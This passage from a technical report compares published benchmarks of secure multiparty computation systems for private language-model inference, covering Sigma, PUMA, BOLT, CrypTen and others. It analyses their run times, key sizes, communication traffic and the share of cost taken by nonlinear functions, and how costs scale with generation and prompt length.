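| *PUMA*, LLaMA-7B | 8 | 3 | Semi-honest | 128 CPU threads | 20 Gbps, 0.1 ms | 200 s | 1.8 GB | None needed |
| *BOLT*, BERT-base | 128 | Server and client | Semi-honest | CPU | Fast local link | 295–354 s | 59.6 GB | Yes |
| *BOLT* with word elimination, BERT-base | 128 | Server and client | Semi-honest | CPU | – | – | 25.7 GB | Yes |

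*Sigma* reports a time for a model with 13 billion weights that is only slightly longer than the time *PUMA* reports for one with 110 million. *Sigma*'s apparent advantage comes partly from the protocols and partly from differences in what each group counted and which machines it used.

### Preprocessing and key sizes

*Sigma* reports an online time of 23 seconds for Llama2-7B, measured from when both machines have the keys for function secret sharing. Before that, the dealer has to generate 255 gigabytes of keys for each party and send them. The paper lists these steps separately.

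| Model, 128 tokens | Keys per party | Generating keys | Sending keys | Online phase | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 16.8 GB | 1.4 s | 14.3 s | 1.7 s | 17.5 s |
| GPT-Neo | 76.2 GB | 6.2 s | 64.8 s | 7.2 s | 78.2 s |
| Llama2-7B | 255.4 GB | 20.1 s | 217.4 s | 23.1 s | 260.6 s |
| Llama2-13B | 419.0 GB | 40.6 s | 356.6 s | 37.6 s | 434.8 s |

Sending the keys takes more than 80 percent of the total time. The 217 seconds for Llama2-7B is the time needed to send 255 gigabytes at 9.4 gigabits per second, so it covers the keys of only one party. A dealer that serves both parties over a single connection needs twice as long.

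Counting preprocessing shrinks *Sigma*'s lead over *CrypTen*. On BERT-base, *Sigma*'s online phase is 12.5 times faster than *CrypTen*, but preprocessing brings its total to 17.5 seconds, only 1.2 times faster than *CrypTen*'s 21.6. This comparison favors *CrypTen*, because its time doesn't include supplying the Beaver triples that it needs from a dealer.

*Sigma* can lose its advantage over *PUMA* once the time to send its keys is included. *PUMA* took 33.9 seconds for BERT-base on a 5 gigabit network, with no advance preparation. On the same network, *Sigma*'s keys would take 27 seconds to send to one party, or 54 seconds to send to both over one connection. The total would be about 30 seconds in the first case and 57 in the second, which is slower than *PUMA* even though *Sigma* runs on GPUs and *PUMA* on ordinary processors. On LLaMA-7B, *Sigma* stays ahead. It needed 72 gigabytes of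 keys per party for a 16-token prompt when Ma and colleagues ran it. At *PUMA*'s 20 gigabits per second, generating and sending these keys and then running the online phase would take about 40 to 70 seconds, while *PUMA* took 200 seconds for half as many tokens.

As with Mosformer, preprocessing matters more the more heavily the parties use the model. *Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares *CrypTen*, *Sigma* and homomorphic encryption on the same hardware, and treats the online time alone as the ideal case. For Llama2-7B, a dealer with a 9.4 gigabit connection to each party can deliver keys for about 400 passes a day over a 128-token prompt, however fast the online phase is. The parties can stockpile keys, but the machines that Gupta and colleagues used have 1 terabyte of memory each, which holds the keys for three such passes. They would have to keep a larger stock on disk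 and read it back quickly enough for the online phase.

Huang and colleagues found that generating and distributing keys accounts for most of the overhead of function secret sharing, and that doing this work during idle time saves neither money nor energy. They also found that the total volume of data determines the price of MPC in a commercial cloud, because providers charge by volume. They put the rent for a machine with one GPU at about $0.001 per second. At that rate, renting the two machines for the online phase of Llama2-7B would cost about 5 cents. If the provider charged 5 cents per gigabyte, the online traffic would add around a dollar and the keys for both parties about $25. States with their own fibre would not pay by the gigabyte, but they would have to build a connection with enough capacity.

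Ma and colleagues report that, for LLaMA-7B, *Sigma* needed 71.6 gigabytes of keys for a 16-token prompt, 95.7 for 32 tokens and 146.1 for 64. These sizes fit a fixed 47 gigabytes plus roughly 1.5 gigabytes per token. The fixed part comes to about seven bytes per weight, which is close to what a random mask for every weight would take. *FuseFSS* has smaller keys per token because it computes the nonlinear functions differently, but its fixed part is the same size. If the fixed part does consist of masks for the weights, the parties could reuse it across queries, which would save two thirds of the keys for a 16-token prompt but less than a fifth for a 128-token one.

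In systems without a dealer, the parties avoid these deliveries but must do the preprocessing work themselves. Mosformer's three parties spent 323 seconds on it for BERT-base. *BOLT* has no separate preprocessing phase that its measurements could leave out. Pang and colleagues chose to optimize the total cost, arguing that a design with a short online phase can raise the overall cost and take extra storage.

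### The slowdown against plaintext inference

Gupta and colleagues give one direct comparison with ordinary inference. LLaMA-7B took 0.37 seconds in plaintext PyTorch and 27 seconds in *Sigma*, which makes *Sigma* 73 times slower. Their main results instead list 23.1 seconds for *Sigma*, which would make it 62 times slower.

Neither factor includes preprocessing. With preprocessing included, *Sigma* takes 261 seconds, about 700 times as long as the plaintext run. Both factors also compare elapsed time, although *Sigma* uses two machines with a GPU each, plus the dealer. If the plaintext run used one machine, the online phase alone uses 125 times as much machine time.

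The plaintext time matters just as much, and 0.37 seconds looks slow. Gupta and colleagues do not state the hardware, prompt length or number format behind it. If they used the same A6000 GPU and a 128-token prompt, the run could have been faster, because the GPU can read 14 gigabytes of 16-bit weights from memory in about 0.02 seconds and the arithmetic for 128 tokens takes no longer than that. *Sigma*'s online phase would probably be several hundred times slower than well-tuned plaintext software.

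A commercial service would widen the gap further by processing many users' queries together, because it then reads each weight from memory once for the whole batch. MPC also benefits from batches, since many queries can share the same rounds, and Huang and colleagues used batches of 128 to measure throughput. But each query still needs its own keys and traffic. The factor of 73 therefore describes how much longer one user waits once the keys are in place, not how many more machines a service would need.

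Slowdown factors can also come out far too low. Ma and colleagues ran the same program with BumbleBee and in plaintext. GPT-2 took 287 seconds under MPC on a CPU and 41 seconds in plaintext on a GPU, which suggests a slowdown factor of only 7. For BERT, the times were 290 and 3.3 seconds, a factor of 88. GPT-2 has nearly the same dimensions as BERT-base, so its plaintext run should not take 12 times as long. Loading and compiling the program probably took up most of the 41 seconds. Checking that the plaintext time is plausible for the hardware before computing a slowdown helps catch such errors.

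The slowdown also varies for other kinds of network. Gupta and colleagues report a slowdown of more than 200 times for VGG16, an image classifier, which takes 2.4 milliseconds in plaintext and half a second in Orca, an earlier system that also uses function secret sharing. Knott and colleagues found slowdowns of 300 to 1,000 times for the small models they ran in *CrypTen*.

### One system, several run times

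Different groups have run the same system on the same model and obtained very different times. For BERT-base with 128 tokens, BumbleBee took 185 seconds in tests by Cheng and colleagues, 290 in tests by Ma and colleagues, and about 300 in tests by Xu and colleagues. For LLaMA-7B, *BumbleBee* reports 8 minutes per generated token, while *PUMA* lists BumbleBee's time as more than 13 minutes for an 8-token prompt. Different machines or software versions could explain these gaps. An estimate based on a single published time for BumbleBee could be off by 60 percent before any other error is counted.

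The times for *BOLT* are further apart. Xu and colleagues measured 22 minutes on a 1 gigabit network, and Ma and colleagues measured 5 to 6 minutes. Sending *BOLT*'s traffic at 1 gigabit per second takes 8.5 minutes, which explains about half of the difference. The choice of test bed also affects the ranking, because a system that sends a tenth as much data has a large advantage on a slow connection but very little on a fast one. Xu and colleagues found BumbleBee more than four times as fast as *BOLT*. Ma and colleagues found the two almost level, but they describe their runs as best-effort attempts that do not allow a direct comparison.

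Published times for *CrypTen* vary similarly. Gupta and colleagues measured 21.6 seconds for BERT-base on GPUs. Dong and colleagues measured 55.3 seconds on CPUs and a slower network when they ran *MPCFormer* with the original softmax and GELU, which amounts to running the model in *CrypTen*. They measured 33.9 seconds for *PUMA*, which is 1.6 times faster than their *CrypTen* result but slower than the GPU result. Their comparison is the better guide to the protocols because both systems ran on the same machines.

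Newer GPUs make *Sigma* only slightly faster. Ma and colleagues ran it on RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which are two generations newer than the A6000, and BERT-base took 1.61 seconds instead of 1.72, while GPT-Neo took 6.3 seconds instead of 7.2. Gupta and colleagues had already found that when *Sigma* runs BERT-large, it spends most of its time copying keys and exchanging messages, which faster GPU arithmetic doesn't speed up. Moving from CPU to GPU helped much more, making *Sigma* up to ten times faster, although the CPU version used only four threads.

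Some published times were not measured over a real network. Ma and colleagues' send and receive times imply a link of more than 50 gigabits per second between the two parties. For an ordinary local network, they calculate the time from the computation, the traffic and the number of rounds. At 1 gigabyte per second and a round trip of 0.5 milliseconds, their formula gives 4.0 seconds for *Sigma* on BERT-base, while Gupta and colleagues measured 1.7 seconds on a real network with slightly more bandwidth. The formula overestimates the time because it adds sending time to receiving time, although parties can send and receive at once. It also assumes ten times the delay of the real network. Huang and colleagues also ran both parties on one machine and calculated the communication time.

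Huang and colleagues add a more basic reservation about all such results. MPC is only useful if the parties do not collude, which is hard to guarantee when one operator runs their machines in the same building. They therefore treat local networks as an optimistic reference point. For states on separate sites, the local results measure how much computing the protocol needs but leave out the added effect of distance.

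### Prompt length and seconds per token

The "five minutes" in *PUMA*'s title is the time LLaMA-7B takes to generate one token from a very short prompt. Dong and colleagues report 122 seconds for a four-token prompt and 200 seconds for an eight-token prompt, or about 20 seconds for each additional token. At that rate, a 128-token prompt would take more than 40 minutes. This extrapolation is crude because it relies on only two short prompts, but it shows that *PUMA*'s 200 seconds and *Sigma*'s 23 seconds are times for very different amounts of work.

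The phrase "seconds per token" can refer to the tokens a model reads or the tokens it writes. Dividing *Sigma*'s 23 seconds by its 128 input tokens gives 0.18 seconds per token read. But the pass produces only one new token, so the user waits 23 seconds for it. A longer answer requires more passes, and how long those take depends on what the parties can reuse from the first.

Even for reading the prompt, dividing the total time by the prompt's length gives an unreliable time per token. In tests by Ma and colleagues, *FuseFSS* took 5.6 seconds for LLaMA-7B with 16 tokens and 8.9 seconds with 64, or 0.35 and 0.14 seconds per token. Some of the work, such as handling the weights, is the same for any prompt, so a longer prompt spreads it over more tokens. For much longer prompts, the time per token rises again because the number of attention scores grows with the square of the length. When Gupta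 and colleagues ran GPT-2 with *Sigma*, doubling the prompt from 64 to 128 tokens multiplied the time by 1.8, and doubling it from 512 to 1,024 multiplied it by 2.8.

To compare two systems, a reader needs results for the same model and prompt length. BERT-base with 128 tokens is the best common reference, because nearly every group reports it. It is less useful for predicting how a system will perform on a large model. *Sigma* took 13 times as long for Llama2-7B as for BERT-base, although Llama2-7B has more than 60 times as many weights.

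### Comparing traffic

Traffic is easier to reproduce than run time, because it depends on the protocol and the model but not on the machine. For *BOLT* on BERT-base, Pang and colleagues report 59.6 gigabytes, Ma and colleagues measured 58.0, and Xu and colleagues measured 63.6. These figures are within 10 percent of one another, but the run times differ by a factor of about four. For an untested network, it is therefore safer to start from the traffic and the number of rounds than to scale a published time.

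However, groups count traffic differently. Ma and colleagues report what one party sends and double it when they calculate times. They counted 1.06 gigabytes per party when they ran *Sigma* on BERT-base. Gupta and colleagues report 0.99 gigabytes for the same model, so their figures are probably per party too. If so, the two parties together send about 24 gigabytes for Llama2-7B, not 12.

*PUMA*'s figures are harder to reconcile. LLaMA-7B's traffic is 0.22 gigabytes per prompt token, only 1.9 times that of GPT2-base. Yet LLaMA-7B evaluates almost ten times as many activation functions per token, and in *Sigma* its traffic is 15 times that of GPT-2. This may be because *PUMA*'s LLaMA figure covers one party and its GPT-2 figure covers all three. An estimate for a larger model that starts from *PUMA*'s 1.8 gigabytes for LLaMA-7B could therefore be several times too low.

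For *CrypTen* on BERT-base, Gupta and colleagues report 8.3 gigabytes and Dong and colleagues report 12.1. Here, too, one group may have counted items that the other left out, such as preprocessing, the embedding lookup, or traffic to and from the user.

### What goes into a speedup

Pang and colleagues report that *BOLT* sends 10.9 times less data than Iron, whose traffic they measured at 281 gigabytes. A factor of 2.3 in that reduction comes from dropping words. *BOLT* uses the attention scores to rank words by importance, sorts them without revealing the order, and drops the least important ones, so the remaining layers process a shorter text. Without this step, *BOLT* sends 59.6 gigabytes, 4.7 times less than Iron. Other systems could also drop words, so the factor of 4.7 is the better measure of *BOLT*'s cryptography. Dropping words may also be less suitable for a model that writes long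 answers, where a detail that seems unimportant at first can matter later.

The speedup of *FuseFSS* over *Sigma* depends on the network and the model, and reaches 1.50 at best. On BERT-base, Ma and colleagues measured a speedup of 1.40 over their fast link. For an ordinary local network they projected only 1.19, because *FuseFSS* saves more computation than traffic, and traffic takes up more of the time on a slower network. The measured speedup was between 1.09 and 1.22 on LLaMA-7B, and between 1.05 and 1.17 on LLaMA-3.1-8B. *FuseFSS* only improves the nonlinear functions, which take up a smaller part of the work in these larger models when the prompts are short. Someone planning for a large model should therefore expect a gain of 5 to 20 percent.

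A faster system is an improvement only if its answers are as good. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, Llama2-7B scored 69.9 percent in *Sigma* and 70.2 percent in plaintext. Llama2-13B scored 73.0 and 73.1 percent. The useful figure in each paper is the difference between the secure and plaintext scores, because accuracy figures from different papers are not comparable. Gupta and colleagues give GPT-2 a plaintext score of 32 percent on LAMBADA, while Ma and colleagues give it 61 percent. Neither score involves encryption, so the two groups must have set up or scored the test differently.

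### The largest model and the fastest pass

The largest model in these measurements is still Llama2-13B, which Gupta and colleagues ran in 2024. *FuseFSS*, published by Ma and colleagues in 2026, went up to LLaMA-3.1-8B and has the shortest times for models with at least 7 billion weights. With a 16-token prompt, it took 5.6 seconds to produce one new token with LLaMA-7B and 6.2 seconds with LLaMA-3.1-8B. These times assume a very fast link and leave out the delivery of the keys, which are 69 and 83 gigabytes respectively. *FuseFSS* treats the weights as public by default, but the fixed 47 gigabytes in the keys for LLaMA-7B suggest that these runs masked the weights.

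*PUMA*, a three-party system without a dealer, had not become faster on LLaMA-7B by October 2025, when its developers still reported about 200 seconds for an 8-token prompt. The survey *From Models to Services* lists eight protocols for cryptographic inference and finds that only *PUMA* and BumbleBee have results for models with 7 billion weights or more. SHAFT, the two-party system from 2025, is among the other six. But the list omits *Sigma*, and the survey covers 2025 and 2026 less thoroughly than earlier years. Another group may therefore have run a larger model, or run the same models faster.

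## Finding which part of the model dominates the cost

Softmax, GELU and layer normalization take most of the run time of private inference in small classifiers, but less than a quarter of *Sigma*'s run time in Llama2-7B and Llama2-13B. An estimate for a large model therefore can't just scale up the number of softmaxes and activations and treat matrix multiplication as minor. Papers on private inference commonly state that the three functions take most of the run time, although ordinary inference spends most of its time on matrix multiplications. Gupta and colleagues give this as their reason for designing new protocols for these functions. *TAMI-MPC* (2026), a proposal for speeding them up, calls them far more dominant in language models than in image classifiers.

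### The evidence from BERT

*MPCFormer* profiled BERT-base in *CrypTen* on a text of 512 tokens, using two GPU machines and a 10 gigabit network.

| Part | Traffic | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 50.3 GB | 34.1 s |
| GELU | 14.8 GB | 9.6 s |
| Matrix multiplications | 3.5 GB | 2.5 s |

Softmax and GELU account for 95 percent of this traffic. Communication took 46.4 of the run's 59.0 seconds, or 79 percent. The times in the table add up to 46.2 seconds, so they are probably communication times only. The profile does not break down the remaining 12.6 seconds of local computation by function, and it has no line for layer normalization.

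*SecFormer* fills both gaps by profiling the same model at the same text length and in the same framework. Softmax took 37.3 of the 71.1 seconds, GELU 16.5, layer normalization 6.6 and everything else 9.4. The three functions together took 85 percent of the time, and 86 percent in BERT-large. Layer normalization accounted for less than 1 percent of the data sent but 9 percent of the time.

Both profiles use long texts, which raises softmax's share of the cost because its traffic grows with the square of the text length. With 128 tokens, Gupta and colleagues measured 3.3 gigabytes of traffic for softmax in *CrypTen* and 3.5 for GELU.

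In *BOLT*, Pang and colleagues count 1,448 megabytes of traffic for softmax in each layer of BERT-base, 1,472 for GELU and 599 for layer normalization, compared with 44 for all the matrix products. This seems to be even stronger evidence that the nonlinear functions dominate the traffic, but the breakdown is incomplete. Twelve such layers add up to 43 gigabytes, while the whole inference sends 59.6, which leaves 28 percent of the traffic unaccounted for. The breakdown also omits more than a third of the rounds.

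Most of the missing traffic probably comes from converting ciphertexts to shares and truncating the results, so the matrix products require more than 44 megabytes.

The run times give a different picture from the traffic. These are for BERT-base with 128 tokens, without word elimination.

| Bandwidth, round trip | Matrix products | Softmax, GELU and normalization | Conversion and truncation | Total |
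|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Gbps, 0.8 ms | 132 s | 45 s | 7 s | 185 s |
| 200 Mbps, 40 ms | 149 s | 1,201 s | 192 s | 1,563 s |
| 100 Mbps, 80 ms | 167 s | 2,463 s | 467 s | 3,139 s |

On the fast network, the matrix products take 71 percent of the time because of the computation on ciphertexts, although they account for only about 1 percent of the data sent. On the slowest network, the three nonlinear functions take 78 percent of the time and the matrix products take 5 percent.

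The 45-second figure may be slightly too low. The three functions send 42 gigabytes, which would take 56 seconds at 3 gigabits per second even if half went in each direction. If the functions took 56 seconds, the matrix products would still take two thirds of the time.

Pang and colleagues cite a finding that Iron, an earlier system, spends about 75 percent of its time on nonlinear functions. But in their own tests of Iron on the fast network, softmax, GELU and normalization took 43 percent of the time and the matrix products took 54 percent.

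### The share in larger models

Gupta and colleagues timed the activation function, softmax and normalization separately in *CrypTen* and *Sigma*, on GPUs and a fast local network. The share of inference time spent on these three operations is the sum of their times divided by the total. All the prompts have 128 tokens. The width is the number of entries in each token's vector.

| Model | Width | Time, *CrypTen* | Time, *Sigma* | Traffic, *CrypTen* | Traffic, *Sigma* |
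|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 76% | 49% | 82% | 54% |
| GPT-2 | 768 | 75% | 46% | 82% | 49% |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 69% | 47% | 78% | 54% |
| GPT-Neo | 2,048 | 42% | 36% | 59% | 45% |
| Llama2-7B | 4,096 | – | 23% | – | 32% |
| Llama2-13B | 5,120 | – | 21% | – | 32% |

*CrypTen* ran out of memory on the two Llama models. For the others, the share is lower in *Sigma* because its protocols speed up the nonlinear functions more than the rest of the computation. On BERT-base, *Sigma* computes the three functions 20 times faster than *CrypTen* and everything else about 6 times faster.

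The share also falls as models get wider, because the matrices grow faster than the number of activations. In BERT and GPT models, a layer of width $d$ has about $12d^2$ weights in its matrices and evaluates the activation function $4d$ times per token. Each token uses every weight once, so the number of weight multiplications per activation is

$$\frac{12d^2}{4d} = 3d.$$

The ratio of weight multiplications to activations is 2,304 for BERT-base and 6,144 for GPT-Neo. For Llama2-7B, whose layers have a different shape, it is about 18,400. Over a whole pass, Llama2-7B needs 76 times as many weight multiplications as BERT-base, but only 9.6 times as many activations and 7.1 times as many softmaxes.

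In *Sigma*, the three nonlinear functions took 6 times as long in Llama2-7B as in BERT-base, and everything else took 20 times as long. The number of multiplications grew by much more than a factor of 20, so matrix arithmetic cannot account for all the time spent on everything else.

### What the rest of the time goes into

The rest is the total minus the three functions. It includes the matrix products, truncation, the embedding lookup and the copying of keys for the linear layers. It also includes any measurement error, since parts timed separately may not add up to the time of a full run. In *SecFormer*'s profile of BERT-base in *CrypTen*, for example, the four parts add up to 1.4 seconds less than the total.

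Sending the model's weights would account for *CrypTen*'s remaining traffic. The matrices in GPT-Neo's layers contain 1.2 billion weights. If both parties send a masked copy of each weight as a 64-bit number, they send 19 gigabytes in total, almost exactly what remains after subtracting the nonlinear functions. The same calculation gives 1.4 gigabytes for BERT-base, where 1.5 remain. *CrypTen* therefore seems to open the masked weights again for every query, so its matrix traffic grows with the square of the width.

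Das and colleagues repeat the claim that nonlinear functions dominate, but add that matrix traffic grows with model size and that matrix products need more communication when the weights are secret-shared. If the parties opened the masked weights only once, they would avoid most of the matrix traffic, and nonlinear functions would account for nearly all the data that *CrypTen* sends for GPT-Neo, instead of 59 percent. A high nonlinear share can therefore result from an efficient method for the matrix products.

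In *Sigma*, copying keys to the GPU took half of the 4.4-second run of BERT-large, and Gupta and colleagues attribute another 28 percent to communication. The run copied 45 gigabytes of keys in 2.2 seconds, or about 20 gigabytes per second. At that rate, copying the 255 gigabytes of keys for Llama2-7B would take over 12 seconds, more than half of its 23-second run.

Many of these keys are for truncation. The weight matrices in one layer of Llama2-7B produce 42,496 numbers per token, or 174 million for 128 tokens across 32 layers. The parties must truncate each one, which makes almost four truncations for each SiLU. If each truncation uses a 633-byte key, the size the general method needs, the keys total 110 gigabytes and take over 5 seconds to copy, about as long as SiLU, softmax and normalization take together.

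Exact truncation relies on comparisons, which *TAMI-MPC* identifies as the main bottleneck in softmax and GELU. Counting truncation as a nonlinear function would raise the nonlinear share for Llama2-7B from 23 percent to about half. A claim about "nonlinear operations" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies whether they include truncation.

### A second check with LLaMA-7B

*PUMA* ran LLaMA-7B in 200 seconds with three parties on ordinary processors, and local computation must have taken most of that time. The run sent only 1.8 gigabytes, which takes 0.7 seconds on a 20 gigabit-per-second network, or about 2 seconds if the figure covers only one of the three parties. Waiting for round trips also takes little time, because at 0.1 milliseconds each, even 100,000 rounds would take only 10 seconds, and *BOLT* needs about 10,500 for BERT-base.

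Dong and colleagues do not break this time down, but their result for GPT2-base helps to estimate how much of it the nonlinear functions take. GPT2-base took 15.5 seconds with a 32-token prompt. LLaMA-7B with 8 tokens evaluates 2.4 times as many activation functions and computes fewer than half as many attention scores. So even if the nonlinear functions took up all of GPT2-base's time, they should take no more than about 37 seconds in LLaMA-7B. The actual figure should be lower, because LLaMA-7B ran on machines with four times as many threads and a faster network.

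The number of weight multiplications, by contrast, is 19 times as high, so most of the 200 seconds probably goes into multiplying the matrices and moving the weights through memory. This estimate assumes that a SiLU takes about as long as a GELU, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of almost three for the nonlinear functions to take half of the time.

Homomorphic encryption shows the same pattern in models of this size. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) profiles one layer of Llama-3-8B with a 128-token input. The linear computation took 44.8 seconds and the nonlinear functions took 5.3. Other operations, including bootstrapping, which refreshes ciphertexts so that the computation can continue, took 9.1 seconds. Some of those 9.1 seconds may be due to the long chains of multiplications in the nonlinear functions, but that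 would not change the linear share of 76 percent. The comparison with MPC is loose, because the parties exchange no data during the computation and the server can read the weights. Encoding these weights for use with ciphertexts took 39 percent of the linear time.

### Where the claim holds

The claim holds for BERT-sized models in secret-sharing systems like *CrypTen*, even on a fast local network. For *BOLT*, it holds only on slow networks. In *Sigma*, the three functions take about half the time in BERT models and less in larger ones.

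The claim remains false for *Sigma* on Llama2-7B when the network is slow. Gupta and colleagues measured a running time of 343 seconds (5.7 minutes) over a connection with 305 megabits per second and a round trip of 60 milliseconds. Sending the 12.1 gigabytes takes about 317 of those seconds, including 102 for the three functions. Even if the three functions also caused all of the remaining 26 seconds, they would account for only 37 percent of the total. On slow networks, a function's share of the traffic is therefore a better guide to its share of the running time than measurements from a local network.

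The nonlinear functions' share of the runtime also limits the speedup from improving them. Removing all three would make *CrypTen* about 4.2 times faster on BERT-base, but *Sigma* only 1.3 times faster on Llama2-7B. This is consistent with *FuseFSS*'s small gains over *Sigma* on models of that size. States that use a protocol like *Sigma* would therefore gain little speed from retraining a large model with simpler functions, and more from faster truncation and smaller keys.

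## Allowing for text generation, long prompts and mixture-of-experts models

Most published measurements cover one pass through the model over a text of 128 tokens or fewer. A language model needs one pass for every token it generates, so a 300-token answer takes 300 passes. Real prompts can also run to thousands of tokens, and many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which is difficult to run on secret shares.

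### Generating text on shares

A language model generates text in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time, each from the text so far. Ordinary software keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens in an attention cache, so each decoding pass processes only the newest token.

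Dong and colleagues found that generating a second token with LLaMA-7B from an 8-token prompt raised the total time from 200 to 365 seconds and the traffic from 1.8 to 3.9 gigabytes. The second token alone took 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes. Their system sends 0.22 gigabytes per token processed, so the added traffic matches a pass over nine tokens, which suggests that the system had no cache and processed the whole text again. To generate a 100-token answer to the same prompt this way, it would process 5,750 tokens in total and send about 1.3 terabytes. A cache would reduce this to 107 tokens and about 24 gigabytes, plus a little more for attention to the earlier tokens.

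The parties can store the cache as shares, but this takes more memory. Llama2-7B has 262,144 keys and values per token. With 64-bit numbers and two shares per party, as in replicated secret sharing, each party stores 4.2 megabytes per token, or 17 gigabytes for a conversation of 4,000 tokens. The plaintext cache would take 2 gigabytes. If the parties use Beaver triples, they only have to open the masked keys and values once, as with weights.

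A cache reduces the arithmetic and the traffic, but not the number of communication rounds, because the parties must repeat every layer's message exchanges for each new token. A 300-token answer therefore takes about 300 times as many rounds as a single pass. These rounds add the most delay when the parties are far apart.

After the last layer, the parties hold shares of a score for every token in the vocabulary. To find the highest of 32,000 scores, they need 31,999 secure comparisons, arranged in 15 levels. At the rates listed in *SecFormer*, this takes 120 rounds of communication and about 16 megabytes of traffic, including the traffic needed to track which token has the highest score. Sampling a token takes more work because the parties first have to turn the scores into probabilities.

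The chosen token is still secret, so the parties have to look up its embedding as they do for prompt tokens, by comparing it with the whole vocabulary. Dong and colleagues say this lookup is why their lead over *MPCFormer* on GPT-2 shrinks as the text gets longer. Their system sent less than half as much data as *MPCFormer* with 16 tokens, but slightly more with 64. In *MPCFormer*, the user does the first step of the lookup locally by preparing the list of zeros with a single 1 at the right token.

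The user could do the same during decoding if the parties sent their shares of the scores after each pass. The user would pick the next token and return it in shared form, avoiding both the 31,999 comparisons and the secret lookup. But the user would have to stay connected, and would see 32,000 scores per token instead of one word. Those scores would help anyone trying to copy the model, so states that want to protect the weights from their own users should probably accept the extra 16 megabytes.

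Systems that use function secret sharing also need fresh keys for every pass. For LLaMA-7B in *Sigma*, each new token needs about 48.5 gigabytes of keys per party, which a dealer can send in 41 seconds at 9.4 gigabits per second. Of this, 47 gigabytes is fixed and seems to mask the weights. If the parties can reuse that part, each token needs only about 1.5 gigabytes, which takes 1.3 seconds to send. Reuse would save 97 percent of the keys during decoding, a far larger share than for a 128-token prompt.

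### How the cost grows with the prompt

Gupta and colleagues ran GPT-2 in *Sigma* with prompts of 64 to 1,024 tokens. The formula

$$\text{traffic in MB} \approx 5.13\,n + 0.0102\,n^2$$

reproduces all five of their traffic figures for a prompt of $n$ tokens. The last two columns of the table show its two terms.

| Prompt (tokens) | Time | Traffic | Linear part | Quadratic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
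| 64 | 0.86 s | 0.37 GB | 0.33 GB | 0.04 GB |
| 128 | 1.54 s | 0.82 GB | 0.66 GB | 0.17 GB |
| 256 | 3.06 s | 1.98 GB | 1.31 GB | 0.67 GB |
| 512 | 7.50 s | 5.30 GB | 2.63 GB | 2.67 GB |
| 1,024 | 21.36 s | 15.95 GB | 5.25 GB | 10.70 GB |

The linear part comes from work that the parties do once per token, such as GELU, normalization and the products with weight matrices. The quadratic part comes from attention. Every token has a score for every other token, so a prompt of $n$ tokens requires $n$ softmaxes over rows of length $n$ in each head of each layer. Leaving out the masked scores halves the number of scores, but it still grows quadratically. The quadratic part makes up a fifth of the traffic at 128 tokens, half at about 500 and two thirds at 1,024.

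In larger models, the quadratic part of the cost matches the linear part only at longer input lengths, because a larger share of the work is linear. Softmax accounted for 0.90 of the 12.07 gigabytes of traffic that Gupta and colleagues measured for Llama2-7B with 128 tokens. If softmax traffic grows with the square of the number of tokens and all other traffic grows linearly, the two are equal at about 1,600 tokens. At 16,000 tokens, softmax would need 14 terabytes and everything else 1.4. The finding that nonlinear functions take less than a quarter of the time in Llama2-7B therefore applies only to short prompts.

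During decoding with a cache, each pass computes only one new row of scores per head, so its attention work grows in proportion to the length of the text so far. Even so, *MPCache* (Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) profiled GPT-2 decoding with 512 tokens and found that attention took most of the time and traffic under both a two-party and a three-party protocol, with softmax the largest item.

### Discarding unimportant tokens

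Removing tokens from the text reduces both the part of the cost that grows linearly with its length and the part that grows quadratically. Word elimination in *BOLT* removes half of the tokens at the first layer, whatever the text. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025) object in *CipherPrune* that this removes too few tokens from a repetitive text and too many from a dense one. Sorting the tokens to choose which half to remove also takes many secure comparisons.

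*CipherPrune* instead removes tokens layer by layer. The importance of token $i$ is the average attention it receives from all $n$ tokens in all $H$ heads,

$$S_i = \frac{1}{Hn}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{n} A^{(h)}_{j,i},$$

where $A^{(h)}$ is the softmax output of head $h$. The parties can compute this from their shares without communicating. They then compare each $S_i$ with a threshold, which takes one comparison per token, and drop the tokens below it without learning their positions. Less important tokens that remain get simpler polynomials for GELU and softmax.

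Zhang and colleagues report that their system runs about 6.1 times faster than *BOLT* with 128 tokens and 10.6 times faster with 512. Some of this speedup comes from the simpler polynomials, so removing tokens alone would give a smaller one. The thresholds come from a training step that adjusts the model, so states would have to run that step before splitting the weights.

Both parties learn how many tokens remain after each layer. Zhang and colleagues argue that these counts do not compromise the user's data. But they observe that redundancy varies between texts, and particularly between tasks, so the counts must reveal something about what kind of text the user sent. For a government's queries, even that could be sensitive. Pruning a fixed proportion of tokens, as *BOLT* does, avoids this leak but suits some texts badly.

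### Compressing the attention cache

In text generation, the parties can process every token of the prompt but keep only some of the keys and values. Zeng and colleagues found that they could drop almost 60 percent of the cached tokens in LLaMA-2-7B after prefill without hurting the answers. Of the rest, fewer than 20 percent mattered for any one new token. Software can pick out these tokens at each step in plaintext, but parties working on shares have to rank the tokens securely and fetch the chosen ones without learning which they are. This can take more work than it saves. When Zeng and colleagues applied an existing selection method directly, both time and traffic increased.

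Their own method, *MPCache*, makes a permanent cut once, after prefill, based on the attention that each token receives from the last fifth of the prompt. For each new token, the parties then select groups of neighbouring tokens instead of individual ones. They represent a group by the largest and smallest value, $r_i^{\max}$ and $r_i^{\min}$, in each position of its keys, and estimate its relevance to the new token's query $q$ as

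$$\sum_i q_i\left(0.6\,r_i^{\max} + 0.4\,r_i^{\min}\right).$$

The part in brackets stays the same from one token to the next, so each estimate takes only multiplications. Most pairs of adjacent layers also share one selection. Fetching a quarter of a 1,024-token cache took 4.78 seconds and 416 megabytes when the parties picked individual tokens, but 0.065 seconds and 1.1 megabytes with 64 groups.

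With the three-party protocols from *PUMA*, decoding was up to 2.0 times faster and needed 3.4 to 8.4 times less traffic for texts of 512 to 2,048 tokens. Time fell less than traffic because the rest of each pass stays the same. The loss of accuracy varied by task. With 5 percent of the cache, a 7-billion-weight model scored 30.3 instead of 31.2 on questions that combine several documents, but 19.8 instead of 32.5 on finding a particular passage. Keeping 10 percent raised the passage-finding score to 27.8. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent cut can remove a detail that becomes important only later in the conversation.

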